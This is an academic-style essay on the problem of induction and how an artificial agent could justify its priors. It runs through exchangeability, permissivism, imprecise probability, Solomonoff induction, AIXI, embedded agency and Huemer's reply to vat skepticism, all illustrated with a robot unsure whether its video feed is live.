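De Finetti proved a theorem that shows how much a modest assumption can achieve. Suppose that the robot's credences are *exchangeable*, meaning that it gives the same probability to any two sequences of mornings with the same number of open ones, however long the sequences are. Then it must reason as if the door had a fixed but unknown chance θ of being open each morning. Its probability for a particular sequence with k open mornings out of n is

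∫ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(θ),

where μ is its prior over the possible chances. If μ rules out no range of chances, the robot's predictions will follow the frequencies it observes.

In *The subjective Bayesian answer to the problem of induction*, Schwarz rejects the view, held by some admirers of the theorem, that it solves the problem of induction from coherence alone. A robot can be coherent without having exchangeable credences, for example if it expects the door to stay open through morning 300 and then close forever. And a robot with exchangeable credences never learns if it gives all sequences equal probability, because its μ then puts all its weight on θ = 1/2.

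Howson accepted that priors lack an absolute justification, and compared them to the premises of a deductive argument. Logic doesn't establish that the premises are true, but it is still useful for finding out what follows from them. Howson took Hume's problem to be about which inferences are sound, and thought conditionalisation solved it.

De Canson (2025), in *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume's Problem*, argues that Howson can't separate the rule of conditionalisation from the priors. The rule requires an agent to keep as much of its earlier outlook as the new evidence allows, and it's unclear why the agent should do so if that outlook is mere prejudice.

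De Canson's criticism distinguishes two readings of conditionalisation. On the wide-scope reading, an agent ought to avoid having posteriors that don't match its priors and evidence. It could do so by having different priors, so this reading doesn't determine which posteriors it should adopt. On the narrow-scope reading, an agent that has certain priors ought to adopt the posteriors that match them and the evidence. Howson needs the narrow-scope reading because he wants a rule of inference. But the most prominent defence of that reading shows that conditionalising is the most accurate policy as judged by the agent's own prior, which counts for little unless the prior deserves some trust. De Canson concludes that Bayesians must either find a justification for priors or give up conditionalisation as their account of induction.

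A subjectivist could adopt the wide-scope reading and treat the rule as a standard of consistency over time. Even so, relative justification gives the robot almost no support for believing that its feed is live. In ordinary learning, an agent combines its assumptions with data and reaches a conclusion it didn't start with. When hypotheses are observationally equivalent, the data can't change their relative odds, so a robot that assumes odds of 99 to 1 that the feed is live ends with the same odds.

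### Can both robots be rational?

If two robots have the same record, but one starts with odds of 99 to 1 that its feed is live and the other starts with odds of 1 to 99, subjective Bayesians fault neither. *Epistemic risk and permissive rationality (part I)* (2020) rejects the *uniqueness thesis*, the view that every body of evidence requires one particular set of rational attitudes. The post defends *permissivism*, on which some evidence allows more than one set, by arguing that agents can reasonably differ in how much they care about the risk of being inaccurate.

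White argued against permissivism in 2005 with a thought experiment about a pill that gives the taker one of two opposite beliefs at random. If the evidence permits either belief, taking the pill seems as good a way to form a rational opinion as studying the evidence, and few people would accept that. *Impermissive Bayesianism* examines four of White's arguments and finds none successful. One reply to the pill argument is that an agent has its own standards for weighing evidence, and the pill is unreliable by those standards.

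The dispute matters to the robot because permissivism comes in degrees. A moderate permissivist might allow any credence in "live" above 0.9 and forbid the rest. This would be enough for most practical purposes, but it requires a reason for the limit. Someone who accepts uniqueness needs the same kind of reason for a single value. An extreme permissivist needs no such reason, but can't call the second robot unreasonable either. Bradley points out that if any prior is acceptable, someone with crazy priors can reach crazy conclusions from any evidence, including some worse than denying the external world.

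### Ranges of credence

Some philosophers think that an agent without grounds for a precise credence shouldn't have one. They represent its state of mind as a set of probability functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) surveys this approach. The robot's credence in "live" might be the interval from 0.01 to 0.99. The robot updates every function in the set by Bayes' rule. If it sees a flicker that is a hundred times as probable in a generated feed, the interval becomes about 0.0001 to 0.497. If the generated feed imitates a live one perfectly, the interval never changes.

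James Joyce and Brian Weatherson hoped that intervals would also rescue the idea of treating equally supported possibilities equally. In the cube factory, an agent would give the same interval to both ranges of length and to all four ranges of area. Rinard (2014), in *The Principle of Indifference and Imprecise Probability*, proved that this is incoherent unless the interval runs from 0 to 1. If a claim and its negation have the same interval, that interval must be symmetric around 0.5. If it is 0.1 to 0.9, some function in the set gives "length at most 1", and therefore "area at most 1", a probability of 0.9. That leaves 0.1 for the other three ranges of area together, although each should have at least 0.1.

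The proof does not apply to the interval from 0 to 1, but Rinard (2013) argues in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* that such extreme ranges can make learning impossible. If an agent's set of credences in a hypothesis contains every value strictly between 0 and 1, observing a flicker lowers each credence, but the new set still contains every value strictly between 0 and 1.

White raised a different problem, which also applies to the robot. An engineer who knows whether the feed is live takes a fair coin and writes "live" on one side and "generated" on the other, with the true word on the heads side. She then paints over the markings that show which side is heads. The coin lands with "live" showing, so the robot knows that the feed is live if and only if the coin landed heads, and it must have the same credence in both. Either its credence in heads spreads from 0.5 to the whole interval,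 or its credence in "live" narrows to 0.5. White thought that neither change was reasonable. Defenders of imprecise credences usually accept the first.

An interval from 0.01 to 0.99 may accurately describe a robot that has no grounds for an opinion. But a robot in that state is not justified in believing that its feed is live, which is what the second premise of the skeptical argument asserts.

### Learning a prior from experience

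Agents often get priors from earlier data. A robot that has watched five doors in a corridor already has some evidence about the sixth. Statisticians describe this with *hierarchical* models, in which one level of hypotheses supplies the priors for the next.

Suppose the robot considers two hypotheses about the whole corridor. On the "schedule" hypothesis, each door is either always open at nine in the morning or always closed at that time, with probability 1/2 for each. On the "random" hypothesis, each door has a 1/2 chance of being open at nine on any given morning. The robot checks five doors at nine on four mornings each, and no door changes. The probability of what it saw at each door is 1/2 on the schedule hypothesis and (1/2)⁴ = 1/16 on the random one, a likelihood ratio of 8 in favor of the schedule hypothesis. For all five doors, the ratio is 8⁵ = 32,768.

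The robot then finds the sixth door open. If it began with a credence of 0.5 in the schedule hypothesis, it now gives a probability of 0.99998 that this door will be open tomorrow. Without the other five doors, the probability would be 0.75. For a robot that began with a credence of only 0.01, the probability is 0.998 with the other five doors and 0.505 without them. Nearly all of the prior for the sixth door comes from the robot's experience with the other five, and that experience has nearly erased the difference between the two robots' predictions.

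But the robot didn't learn the prior at the top level from these data. It started with some credence in each hypothesis about the corridor, and it assumed that the sixth door belongs with the first five. It could test that assumption in other corridors by adding a level for the building, and then another for the city. However many levels it adds, the prior at the highest one has to come from somewhere other than the data.

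The robot could learn from records how often feeds are live. Suppose a maintenance log shows that, of 1,000 robots like it, 990 had live feeds and 10 had generated ones. If the robot has good reason to trust the log, it is justified in assigning odds of 99 to 1 that its own feed is live, even if no frame could distinguish that feed from a generated one. Priors learned this way address many worries about ordinary tests, but not the possibility that the log is fabricated along with the feed, because the log would then come from the same source that is in doubt.

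A short calculation shows that this limit is general. Let E be everything the robot has ever received, log included, and let H be the claim that its surroundings are real. Consider the conditional "if E, then H", understood as "either E is false or H is true". Its probability before the robot receives anything is

1 − P(E) × P(not-H | E).

After the robot learns E, its credence in the material conditional "if E, then H" is 1 − P(not-H | E), which can't be higher than it was before. *Probability and Scepticism* uses this fact to argue that no one can know such a conditional on the basis of E. The argument assumes, among other things, that an agent can't learn a claim from evidence that lowers its credence in that claim. Even without that assumption, a robot that ends with a credence of 0.99 in H must have given the conditional at least 0.99 before it received any inputs.

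### Priors from architecture and training

In practice, an artificial agent gets its first priors from its designers. Sometimes an engineer types in a number. More often, the prior results from how the designers built the learner, without anyone choosing it explicitly.

An agent can get a prior from the way its parameters are set, even if its designer never ranked any hypotheses. Suppose an artificial neuron predicts whether a door is open from two signals, footsteps and light, each coded as +1 or −1. It predicts "open" when b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive, where x₁ and x₂ are the signals, and an engineer draws b, w₁ and w₂ at random between −1 and 1. This draw gives the neuron a prior over the sixteen possible rules for turning two signals into a prediction. "Always open" and "open if there are footsteps" each have a probability of 1/12, and "open only if there are both footsteps and light"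 has 1/16. "Open if there is exactly one of the two" has zero, because no setting of the three numbers produces that rule.

Mingard and colleagues (2025) studied larger networks in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. According to Sterkenburg, they randomly sampled the parameters of fully connected networks and recorded which function from on-off inputs to an on-off output each network computed. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. The probability of a function roughly followed 2^(−K), where K is its estimated complexity in bits, measured with a standard compression algorithm. A function that needs ten more bits is thus about a thousand times less probable. Changing the distribution of the parameters made little difference. Mingard and colleagues suggest that networks generalise well partly because this bias matches the structure of real data. Bhattamishra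 and colleagues (2023) reported a simplicity bias in transformers, the networks behind most language models.

Mingard and colleagues also saw a resemblance to Solomonoff's universal prior, which favours data that short programs can produce. Sterkenburg doubts that the comparison helps. Every prior favours simplicity under some measure of simplicity, so he would rather ask which kinds of data suit this bias. Researchers can investigate that by experiment for predicting doors.

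The networks in these experiments have priors over functions from inputs to outputs. A live corridor and a perfect imitation of it correspond to the same function from past frames and actions to the next frame, so these priors give the robot no reason to favour one over the other as the source of its feed. If a trained system still expresses more confidence in one, that preference comes from something else, such as the text it learned from or the answers its developers rewarded.

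### Does explaining a prior justify it?

People also have priors they didn't choose. Natural selection presumably favoured ancestors who expected solid objects to persist and rustling grass to hide animals, because those who expected otherwise died more often. This explains why people have these expectations and may give some reason to trust them, since the expectations had to be fairly accurate to be useful.

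The reason doesn't extend to observationally equivalent hypotheses. In a perfectly simulated savannah, creatures that flee from lions outlive creatures that don't, as they would in a real one. So selection favours the same expectations about lions in both places, but it doesn't favour accurate beliefs about which place it is. Likewise, a training algorithm that adjusts a network to reduce its prediction errors makes the same adjustments whether the frames come from a real corridor or a simulated one.

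A prior's causal history can still count for or against it. Suppose an engineer set the robot's odds at 99 to 1 that its camera feed is real because about one feed in a hundred is generated. An externalist can say that this prior comes from a reliable source and is justified, whether or not the robot knows this. If she instead chose the number because robots that doubt their cameras don't move, she would have chosen it no matter how common generated feeds were. A robot that discovers this loses a reason to trust its prior. In both cases, though, whoever assesses the prior is relying on beliefs about the external world.

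Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, accepts this kind of circle in his essay *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008). He says he can examine his trust in induction and Occam's razor only by using his current mind, which already relies on them. He can check how well they have worked, study how evolution produced the brain that uses them, and look for improvements. He considers this different from refusing to question a belief, because the examination uses everything he knows and can lead him to change his methods. He grants that a mind with the opposite principles could also endorse itself, but he doesn't think this is a reason to abandon his own.

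This is sensible advice for an agent that has to start with some prior, and examining its priors this way can expose an inconsistency or a prior that came from an unreliable source. But it doesn't settle the disagreement between the two robots. The robot that starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favor of a working camera learns about engineers and cameras from its feed and concludes that its camera probably works. The robot that starts at 1 to 99 reads the same manuals and takes them to be part of the fabrication. It can't then use those manuals as evidence that engineers fabricate feeds, but its prior never depended on them.

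## Does a prior based on program length solve the problem?

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic information theory, proposed a single prior for every prediction problem. It gives higher probability to data that short computer programs can produce. Some advocates think it solves the problem of induction, or comes as close as anyone can. If they are right, the robot's prior can be determined mathematically, so its designers don't need to choose one.

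### Random bits on a universal machine

A *universal machine* is a computer that can run any program. It reads its program as a string of bits and prints another string of bits, in which 1 can stand for a morning with the door open and 0 for a morning with it closed. If we choose each bit of the program by tossing a fair coin, the probability of getting a particular program of L bits is 2^(−L), which is about one in a thousand for 10 bits and one in a million for 20.

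Solomonoff's prior for a record x is the probability that the machine, fed random bits in this way, prints something that begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−L(p)).

The sum runs over the programs p that make the machine print x, leaving out any that only add bits to a program already in the sum. As Neth (2022) explains in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, a record gets more probability if the programs for it are shorter or if there are more of them. The robot predicts by conditioning on its record, so after x, its probability for an open door is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1.

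A real universal machine has infinitely many programs, but imagine a toy machine on which only four print anything.

| Program | Length in bits | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Print 1 forever | 3 | 128/1024 |
| Print 10 over and over | 5 | 32/1024 |
| Print 1 four times, then 0 forever | 8 | 4/1024 |
| Print 1 four times, then 01 over and over | 10 | 1/1024 |

The weights add up to less than 1 (165/1024) because most sequences of tosses make this machine print nothing, but predictions depend only on the ratios between the weights. All four programs print a 1 first, so one open morning rules out none of them. The probability that the door will be open on the second morning is 133/165, or about 0.81. If it is open, the alternating program is ruled out. After four open mornings, the probability of a fifth is 128/133, or about 0.96. If the door is closed on the fifth morning, only the last two programs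 remain, with credences of 0.8 and 0.2, and the robot assigns probability 0.8 to the door being closed on the sixth morning too.

This prior has an advantage over Laplace's, which gives zero probability to the hypothesis that the door will be open every morning forever, however many open mornings the robot has seen. With this prior, the robot in the toy case gives that hypothesis a credence of 0.96 after four open mornings. In their case for Solomonoff's method in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), Samuel Rathmanner and Marcus Hutter list this "confirmation problem" among those the method addresses. The prior also covers random processes, since a program can use later coin tosses to decide what to print.

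### A guarantee for every sequence

The main argument for the method is a theorem that limits how badly it can predict. If a predictor gives probability p to the outcome that occurs, its *log loss* is −log₂ p bits. The loss is 0 bits if p = 1, 1 bit if p = 1/2, and about 3.3 bits if p = 0.1. Adding the losses over a sequence x corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the total loss is −log₂ μ(x), where μ(x) is the probability that the predictor gives to the whole sequence.

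Now take a pool of predictors, give each predictor i a positive weight w(i), and mix them:

ξ(x) = Σ w(i) μᵢ(x).

No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms, and ξ(x) ≥ w(i) μᵢ(x). Taking logarithms and changing signs gives

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μᵢ(x) − log₂ w(i).

The mixture's total loss therefore exceeds that of predictor i by at most −log₂ w(i) on every sequence, of any length. A predictor with a 100-bit program has weight 2^(−100), so the extra loss is at most 100 bits. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) derives the same bound for universal machines, where the extra loss is at most the program's length.

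If a 100-bit program prints the door's whole history correctly, its loss is zero. The mixture can then give the true outcome a probability of 1/2 or less on at most 100 mornings, because each such morning adds at least one bit to its total loss, which can't exceed 100 bits. It can give the true outcome a probability of 0.9 or less on at most 657 mornings.

The proof doesn't require the future to resemble the past or the mornings to be independent. If every predictor in the pool fails to predict the door, the mixture fails too, but it does only slightly worse than the best of them.

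A loss of 100 bits may still be a lot for a robot that has seen 200 mornings. A robot that learns nothing and gives "open" a probability of 0.5 every day loses exactly 200 bits. Under the guarantee for a 100-bit program, the mixture can lose half as much, and for a program longer than 200 bits, it can do worse than the robot that learns nothing.

### Doing as well as any method could

An argument Hans Reichenbach made in the 1930s suggests how such a theorem might be useful. He accepted that nobody can show that induction will succeed, and tried to show instead that it will succeed if any method does. Philosophers call this kind of argument a *vindication*. His rule was to expect the long-run proportion of open mornings to equal the proportion so far. This rule will eventually find the long-run proportion if the proportion settles down, and no rule can find it otherwise because it doesn't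 exist.

But many other rules also find the right proportion in the end. A robot could predict for the first million mornings that the door will almost never be open, then switch to Reichenbach's rule, and it would still get there. His argument gives no reason, on morning 200, to prefer a robot that has used his rule from the start to this one.

Gerhard Schurz's *meta-induction* is a modern version that avoids this problem by counting losses along the way. The robot tracks the record of every prediction method available to it and gives more weight to those that have done well. If it starts with 1,000 methods of equal weight and mixes them as above, its total loss will never exceed the best method's by more than log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. The methods can include counterinduction or a fortune-teller, and the robot will come to follow the fortune-teller if that method has the best record.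 Schurz then adds the empirical premise that ordinary induction has had the best record so far, and concludes that a meta-inductivist should go on using it.

Sterkenburg (2016) suggests in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* that Solomonoff's method is best understood as the limiting case of this approach. If every prediction method anyone could design is a computer program, a mixture of all programs competes with every possible method.

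I would be a strong reason to adopt the method as a policy, but less of a reason to believe what it predicts.

In a world where every method fails, a robot that does as well as it can will still get most of its predictions wrong. The guarantee also covers only the sum of losses over time, so the method with the best record so far may fail tomorrow and cause the robot to predict wrongly too.

### Which machine?

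A program's length depends on the machine that runs it. Suppose the engineer rewires the toy machine so that "print 1 forever" takes 8 bits and "print 1 four times, then 0 forever" takes 3. After four open mornings, the robot's probability for a fifth is now 4/133, or about 0.03, instead of 0.96. The two machines can run the same programs, and the robot follows Solomonoff's method exactly on either one.

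A prior based on program length faces the problem of grue again, because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Neth notes that in Python, two short lines are enough to print zeros forever, while printing ten zeros and then ones takes several more. But someone could design a "gruesome" language in which the second program is shorter, and there is no neutral language in which to compare the two programs.

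Defenders usually reply with the *invariance theorem*. Any universal machine can imitate any other if its program begins with a suitable translator. If the translator is c bits long, then any n-bit program on the second machine has an equivalent of at most n + c bits on the first. So the prior from the first machine is never less than 2^(−c) times the prior from the second, and its total log loss is at most c bits greater. Each prior gives positive probability to whatever the other does, so by the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, robots that use the two priors are each certain that they will come to agree. But Sterkenburg notes that for any two of these priors, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

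The theorem puts no limit on c. For any finite record, someone can build a universal machine on which that record has a very short program, and another on which it has only very long ones. If the translator is 1,000 bits long, a robot using a gruesome machine could incur as much extra loss, compared with one using a natural machine, as it would by giving probability 0.5 to 1,000 events that were sure to happen, or one a day for nearly three years.

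A defender can correctly say that a thousand bits of loss are trivial for the average prediction, since a robot with a camera receives millions of bits a second. But the bound doesn't determine which predictions the loss comes from. The robot could predict almost every pixel well and still be confidently wrong about whether the door will close next week, which would add only a few bits of loss.

Nobody has found a principled way to choose a natural machine, which would be the obvious remedy. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes an attempt by Markus Müller. He imagined moving at random from one universal machine to another, with a move being more probable if it needs a shorter translator. He hoped that the process would settle into a stable distribution over machines, which could serve as a neutral starting point, but no such distribution exists.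 Requiring a short translator from some reference machine doesn't help, because the reference machine must also be chosen. Solomonoff looked for an objective machine for years, and eventually accepted that the choice is subjective and expresses prior information.

### Bad priors for agents that act

The choice of machine matters more if the agent also acts. Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, uses a version of Solomonoff's prior over environments and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter show that a bad choice of machine can make AIXI follow almost any policy, no matter how poor.

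Suppose the policy is to stay at the charging station. Take an ordinary universal prior and add an environment that behaves just as the ordinary prior predicts while the robot stays, but gives it zero reward forever once it leaves. Let the odds be 100 to 1 in favour of this extra environment. The robot's observations at the charger are equally probable under the extra environment and the ordinary prior, so the odds remain 100 to 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, leaving has an expected value of at most 1/101, or about 0.0099. The robot will therefore stay as long as it expects staying to be worth more than 0.01.

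Leike and Hutter call this a *dogmatic prior*. It meets every formal requirement for a universal prior, and the machine that defines it can imitate the ordinary one with a translator of at most 7 bits. A difference of 7 bits would barely affect a robot that only predicts. But this robot could find its mistake only by leaving the charger, and its prior makes it expect a terrible outcome if it leaves. There can therefore be no invariance theorem for AIXI.

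Designers can make the agent explore more than its own calculations recommend. One such agent approaches the best achievable value on average, whichever machine its designers use. To do that, it must take some exploratory actions that it considers very likely to reduce its reward or be dangerous, and it may get stuck in a trap, where even the best policy earns little.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

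No computer can calculate Solomonoff's prior. The robot would have to find every program that prints its record, but some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general procedure can identify them all. Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument shows that a cleverer design could not remove this defect.

For every computable predictor, there is a computable sequence on which it fails forever and another computable predictor succeeds. Suppose a program controls the door. Each morning it calculates the predictor's probability that the door will be open, keeps the door closed if that probability is at least 1/2, and opens it otherwise. The predictor never gives more than 1/2 to what happens, so it loses at least one bit every morning. Since the predictor is computable, the door's history is too, and another predictor that contains a copy of the program gets every morning right.

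A mixture of all computable predictors does nearly as well as any of them, but it cannot itself be computable, since Putnam's argument would then apply to it. This undermines the vindication, because the mixture is not a possible method if a possible method has to be one that a computer can run.

Solomonoff and Leonid Levin's version is meant to avoid this by relaxing the requirement. A computer can approach M(x) from below by running more and more programs for longer and adding the weight of each one that prints x. The wider class of functions that a computer can approach in this way contains its own universal mixtures. But a prediction is a ratio, M(x1)/M(x), and as the two estimates grow, the ratio can move up or down. The robot can calculate a series of guesses that converge on the right probability, but it never knows how close it is. It has to act at some point. Sterkenburg observes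 that if it uses a computable rule to decide when to stop calculating, the resulting predictor is itself computable, so some sequence defeats it.

One can also drop the claim that the prior competes with all possible methods, and claim only that it will learn any computable pattern. This assumes that the world produces computable data, which is a large assumption to make before seeing any data. The statistician Mark Schervish remarked that, as far as he knew, nature was not subject to the same computability restrictions as statisticians.

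### Neth's dilemma

Solomonoff thought his prior could serve as a "gold standard" even though nobody can compute it. A robot could, for example, spend a fixed time searching for programs and use the ones it found. With more time, it would come closer to the ideal.

Neth argues that this reply conflicts with the reply about the choice of machine. Solomonoff priors from different machines converge because each gives positive probability to every computable sequence. By Putnam's argument, every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Different priors may exclude different sequences, so two computable approximations need not converge. One robot may even have to give positive probability to shared evidence driving the two robots towards maximal disagreement.

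Neth's simplest illustration uses a prior that gives every sequence of a given length the same probability. A robot with this prior gives "open" a probability of 0.5 every morning, so a door that stays closed forever defeats it. A second robot might be certain from the start that the door will stay closed. If it does, the first robot will always give "open" a probability of 0.5, and the second will always give it 0. No one would want an approximation to behave like either robot, but Sterkenburg points out that any computable predictor counts as an approximation, given a suitable universal machine and suitable limits on the search.

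A designer could make the approximations converge by accepting only those that exclude the same sequences. But the designer would then have to choose which computable patterns to exclude before seeing any data, and Solomonoff's prior was supposed to make that kind of assumption unnecessary. Another answer is that the robot's real prior is the uncomputable one, and the approximation is only a tool for calculating it. Neth doubts that a physical machine can have an uncomputable prior, since a computable one would be enough to account for everything the machine represents or does. The dilemma seems sound to me within its limits.

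It leaves subjective Bayesians unharmed, as Neth says, because they never expected a prior free of substantive assumptions.

### Does simplicity do the work?

People often present Solomonoff's theory as a justification of Occam's razor, the principle that simpler hypotheses deserve preference. They argue that Solomonoff's predictors favour data with short programs and provably converge to the truth whenever a computable process generates the data, so a preference for simplicity leads to the truth.

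In his 2016 paper, Sterkenburg uses a theorem by Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Hutter to show what is wrong with this argument. The theorem establishes that Solomonoff's predictors are exactly the Bayesian mixtures over all *effective* hypotheses, those that a computer can at least approximate from below, with weights that a computer can approximate in the same way. So one can describe the same predictors without mentioning program length. The argument is then circular, because it shows only that predictors built on the assumption that an effective process generates the data are reliable if that assumption is true.

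The proof of the regret bound supports this diagnosis. It uses only *dominance*, which means that the probability the mixture assigns is never less than some fixed fraction of the probability each predictor in the pool assigns. The proof therefore works for any positive weights, including those of the rewired toy machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* also cites a proof that some non-Solomonoff priors have the same optimality properties.

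A weak preference for short programs is unavoidable. At most 1,000 programs can have a probability of 0.001 or more, since otherwise the total would exceed 1, and the same reasoning applies to any other threshold. Sufficiently long programs must therefore have very low probabilities. But this constraint allows a robot to rank the billion shortest programs in any order, and it would still hold if someone shuffled all the probabilities at random. It therefore has little to do with what scientists mean by a simple theory.

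Hutter has since helped to develop a defence that gives up absolute simplicity. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, begin by arguing that every learner needs some initial bias. They ask how to predict the other values of a function on the numbers 0 to 18 that takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The rule "return x" fits, and so does the rule "return the remainder when x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 is divided by 19". For an input of 0, the first gives 0 and the second 9. Each belongs to a family of 361 similar formulas, so a guarantee that depends only on the number of rules, like the one for finite samples, can't favour either.

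Evolution does not remove the need for a bias. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine creatures that each compute some fixed function and survive a day only if they give the right output. If the first generation contains every possible function equally often, the creatures that survive three days do no better than chance on the fourth. Real evolution could do better because simple circuits arise more often in nature than complicated ones.

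On their view, a learner should favour *accessibility*. They measure how inaccessible a piece of information is by the length of the shortest pointer to it from the learner's "vantage point", which includes everything the learner already has. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone who has a copy can find it from the title alone. They then apply Solomonoff's method to programs that can consult all this information. They prove that another predictor can beat the resulting predictor only to the extent that its code contains additional information about the data. A program that happened to contain next year's record of the door would beat the robot, but the robot could have found that program only by luck.

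This answers the problem of the machine better than the invariance theorem does, because a robot's situation fixes its vantage point and nobody has to choose it. It also explains why a robot that loses to a clairvoyant program hasn't necessarily reasoned badly. But it makes the standard relative to the vantage point. If an engineer builds one robot with a primitive operation for "open until morning 300, then closed", that rule is highly accessible to the robot, which may reasonably disagree with a robot that lacks the operation. A fabricated maintenance log is also as accessible as a genuine one. The ideal predictor remains uncomputable, as Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge, though they see some evidence that leading AI systems roughly approximate it. Sterkenburg would ask what that adds, since every computable system approximates some version of the ideal.

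Other ways of choosing a prior aren't obviously better, and Solomonoff's method at least makes its assumptions explicit enough for people to prove theorems about them.

### Different worlds, same data

Even a perfect solution to these difficulties would solve only Hume's problem. Suppose one program calculates what happens in a real corridor and prints what a camera there would record. Another calculates what happens in an office where a computer is rendering the corridor, and prints the frames from that computer. If the two outputs are identical, no record will ever change the relative odds of the two programs.

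Those odds have a definite value on a given machine. If the corridor program is 300 bits long and the office program is 310, the odds are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to 1 in favour of the corridor. Realistic programs would be far longer, but only the difference in length affects the odds. On another universal machine, the office program may be 10 bits shorter, which makes the odds 1,024 to 1 in favour of the office. Convergence can't settle this disagreement, because it concerns only predictions about the frames.

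The regret bound does not justify the odds between the two programs either. Let μ(x) be the probability that both programs give to a record x. Together they contribute [w(corridor) + w(office)] × μ(x) to the mixture. Moving nearly all the weight from one program to the other would leave the sum unchanged, so every prediction and every loss would also stay the same. An argument that the prior predicts well therefore does not support the odds it assigns between worlds that produce the same data. Some writers also worry that worlds containing simulators could dominate the prior.

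A robot can use Solomonoff's method to predict what it will see next without settling what is out there, and a program that predicts the frames well need not contain anything that corresponds to a door. Solomonoff may not have minded this. According to Sterkenburg, he liked that Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic went straight from data to probabilities without considering theories that might explain the data.

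### An agent inside the world it models

The standard theory also places the agent outside its world, connected to it only by a stream of inputs and outputs. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares this agent to a person playing a video game, who sees only the screen, touches only the controller, and can in principle hold the whole game in mind. A real robot is more like a character in the game. Its camera, battery and processor are part of the building, so a leaking pipe could change how it reasons.

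An agent that is smaller than its world can't store a complete and accurate model of it. The theorems in Solomonoff's theory about converging to the truth assume that the true hypothesis is one of the programs in the mixture. For a robot in a building, every hypothesis it can use is a simplification that is false in some details. We can still use a regret bound to compare the robot with other predictors small enough to fit inside it, but not with the truth.

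The agent also has to model itself. AIXI considers only environments that a computer can at least approximate, but AIXI itself is harder to compute than any of them, so it has no accurate hypothesis about a world that contains AIXI. The same problem arises when two such agents meet at a narrow doorway, because each must predict which way the other will go, and that depends on what the other predicts. Putnam's door shows that a predictor can be wrong every time, since a world that contains a copy of the predictor can do the opposite of whatever the copy predicts.

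A program for a whole world also doesn't determine the robot's observations until something specifies which part of that world is the robot. Picking out one camera among about a million takes another 20 bits.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) made progress on self-reference in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their agents form beliefs about whole universes that include the agents themselves, and they predict their own actions as well as their percepts. An agent can then treat its own behaviour as evidence about other agents. For example, if a robot turns left at a doorway, it has some reason to expect that another robot with the same program would turn left there too.

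Meulemans and colleagues keep the truth among the hypotheses by using a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will probably do, even if those programs consult the same device. It avoids contradictions by answering at random when either definite answer would make itself false. They show that agents with this device can have consistent beliefs about one another, and that the agents' predictions converge to the truth. But no physical machine has a perfect reflective oracle. A robot modeling its building still has to fit the model, including some representation of itself, into a memory that takes up a small part of the building.

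## Is a simulated or deceptive world a worse explanation of the same data?

A mechanic who finds a nail in a flat tyre concludes that the nail let the air out. Nobody takes seriously the idea that a ghost let the air out and then pushed the nail in, although it fits everything the mechanic can see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) uses "abduction" to mean reasoning in which explanatory considerations help to justify a hypothesis. Philosophers often call this *inference to the best explanation*, and some think it gives people a reason to reject skeptical hypotheses. If they are right, a robot could have good reason to believe that its video feed is live, even though a perfect imitation would give it the same frames.

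### The skeptic's argument in eight steps

The standard skeptical argument has as a premise that nobody is justified in ruling out a fabricated world. In *Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories*, Huemer (2016) gives a longer version that defends this premise. It concerns the vat hypothesis, on which the agent is a brain in a vat and scientists with a supercomputer cause its experiences.

1. The agent is justified in believing that it perceives a real world only if it is justified in rejecting the vat hypothesis.
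2. It is justified in rejecting the vat hypothesis only if it has a reason that doesn't depend on experience, or if its experiences are evidence against the hypothesis.
3. It has no reason to reject the vat hypothesis that doesn't depend on experience.
4. The vat hypothesis predicts that the agent's experiences would be just as they are.
5. If a hypothesis predicts some evidence, that evidence doesn't count against it.
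6. So the agent's experiences are not evidence against the vat hypothesis (from 4 and 5).
7. So the agent is not justified in rejecting the vat hypothesis (from 2, 3 and 6).
8. So the agent is not justified in believing that it perceives a real world (from 1 and 7).

Huemer grants that the vat hypothesis, like nearly everything, has a probability above zero, but he denies that this makes people's ordinary beliefs unjustified. He thinks either step 3 or step 4 is false, depending on how much the vat hypothesis includes.

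### Why the vat hypothesis predicts so little

The *broad* vat hypothesis includes only the brain, the scientists and the computer, and leaves open what experiences they produce. To show how little this predicts, Huemer used a computer to generate 200 images of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, with a random colour for each pixel. They all looked like the same meaningless static, as nearly every possible image does. If the scientists' computer can produce any sequence of experiences, and each is equally probable, then the chance of one that seems to show lasting objects is practically nil. Step 4 is therefore false for the broad hypothesis.

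A skeptic can reply that scientists don't choose sequences at random, so Huemer also considers what they might want and be able to do. They might want to give the brain pleasure, a sensation of purple, a work of art or a funny story, and he thinks many of these purposes make more sense than faithfully copying a dull life. They would also need a computer with no visible delays or breakdowns, and programmers who leave no visible bugs in an enormous program. He thinks all this is very improbable, though he gives no figure.

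Huemer prefers this second calculation because he thinks an agent should apply the principle of indifference to causes rather than effects when it can. He uses the same rule for puzzles like the cube factory. If a driver takes between one and two hours to cover 100 miles, the chance that the trip took less than an hour and a half is 1/2 if all durations are treated as equally likely, and 2/3 if all speeds are. Huemer chooses 2/3 because the speed explains the duration.

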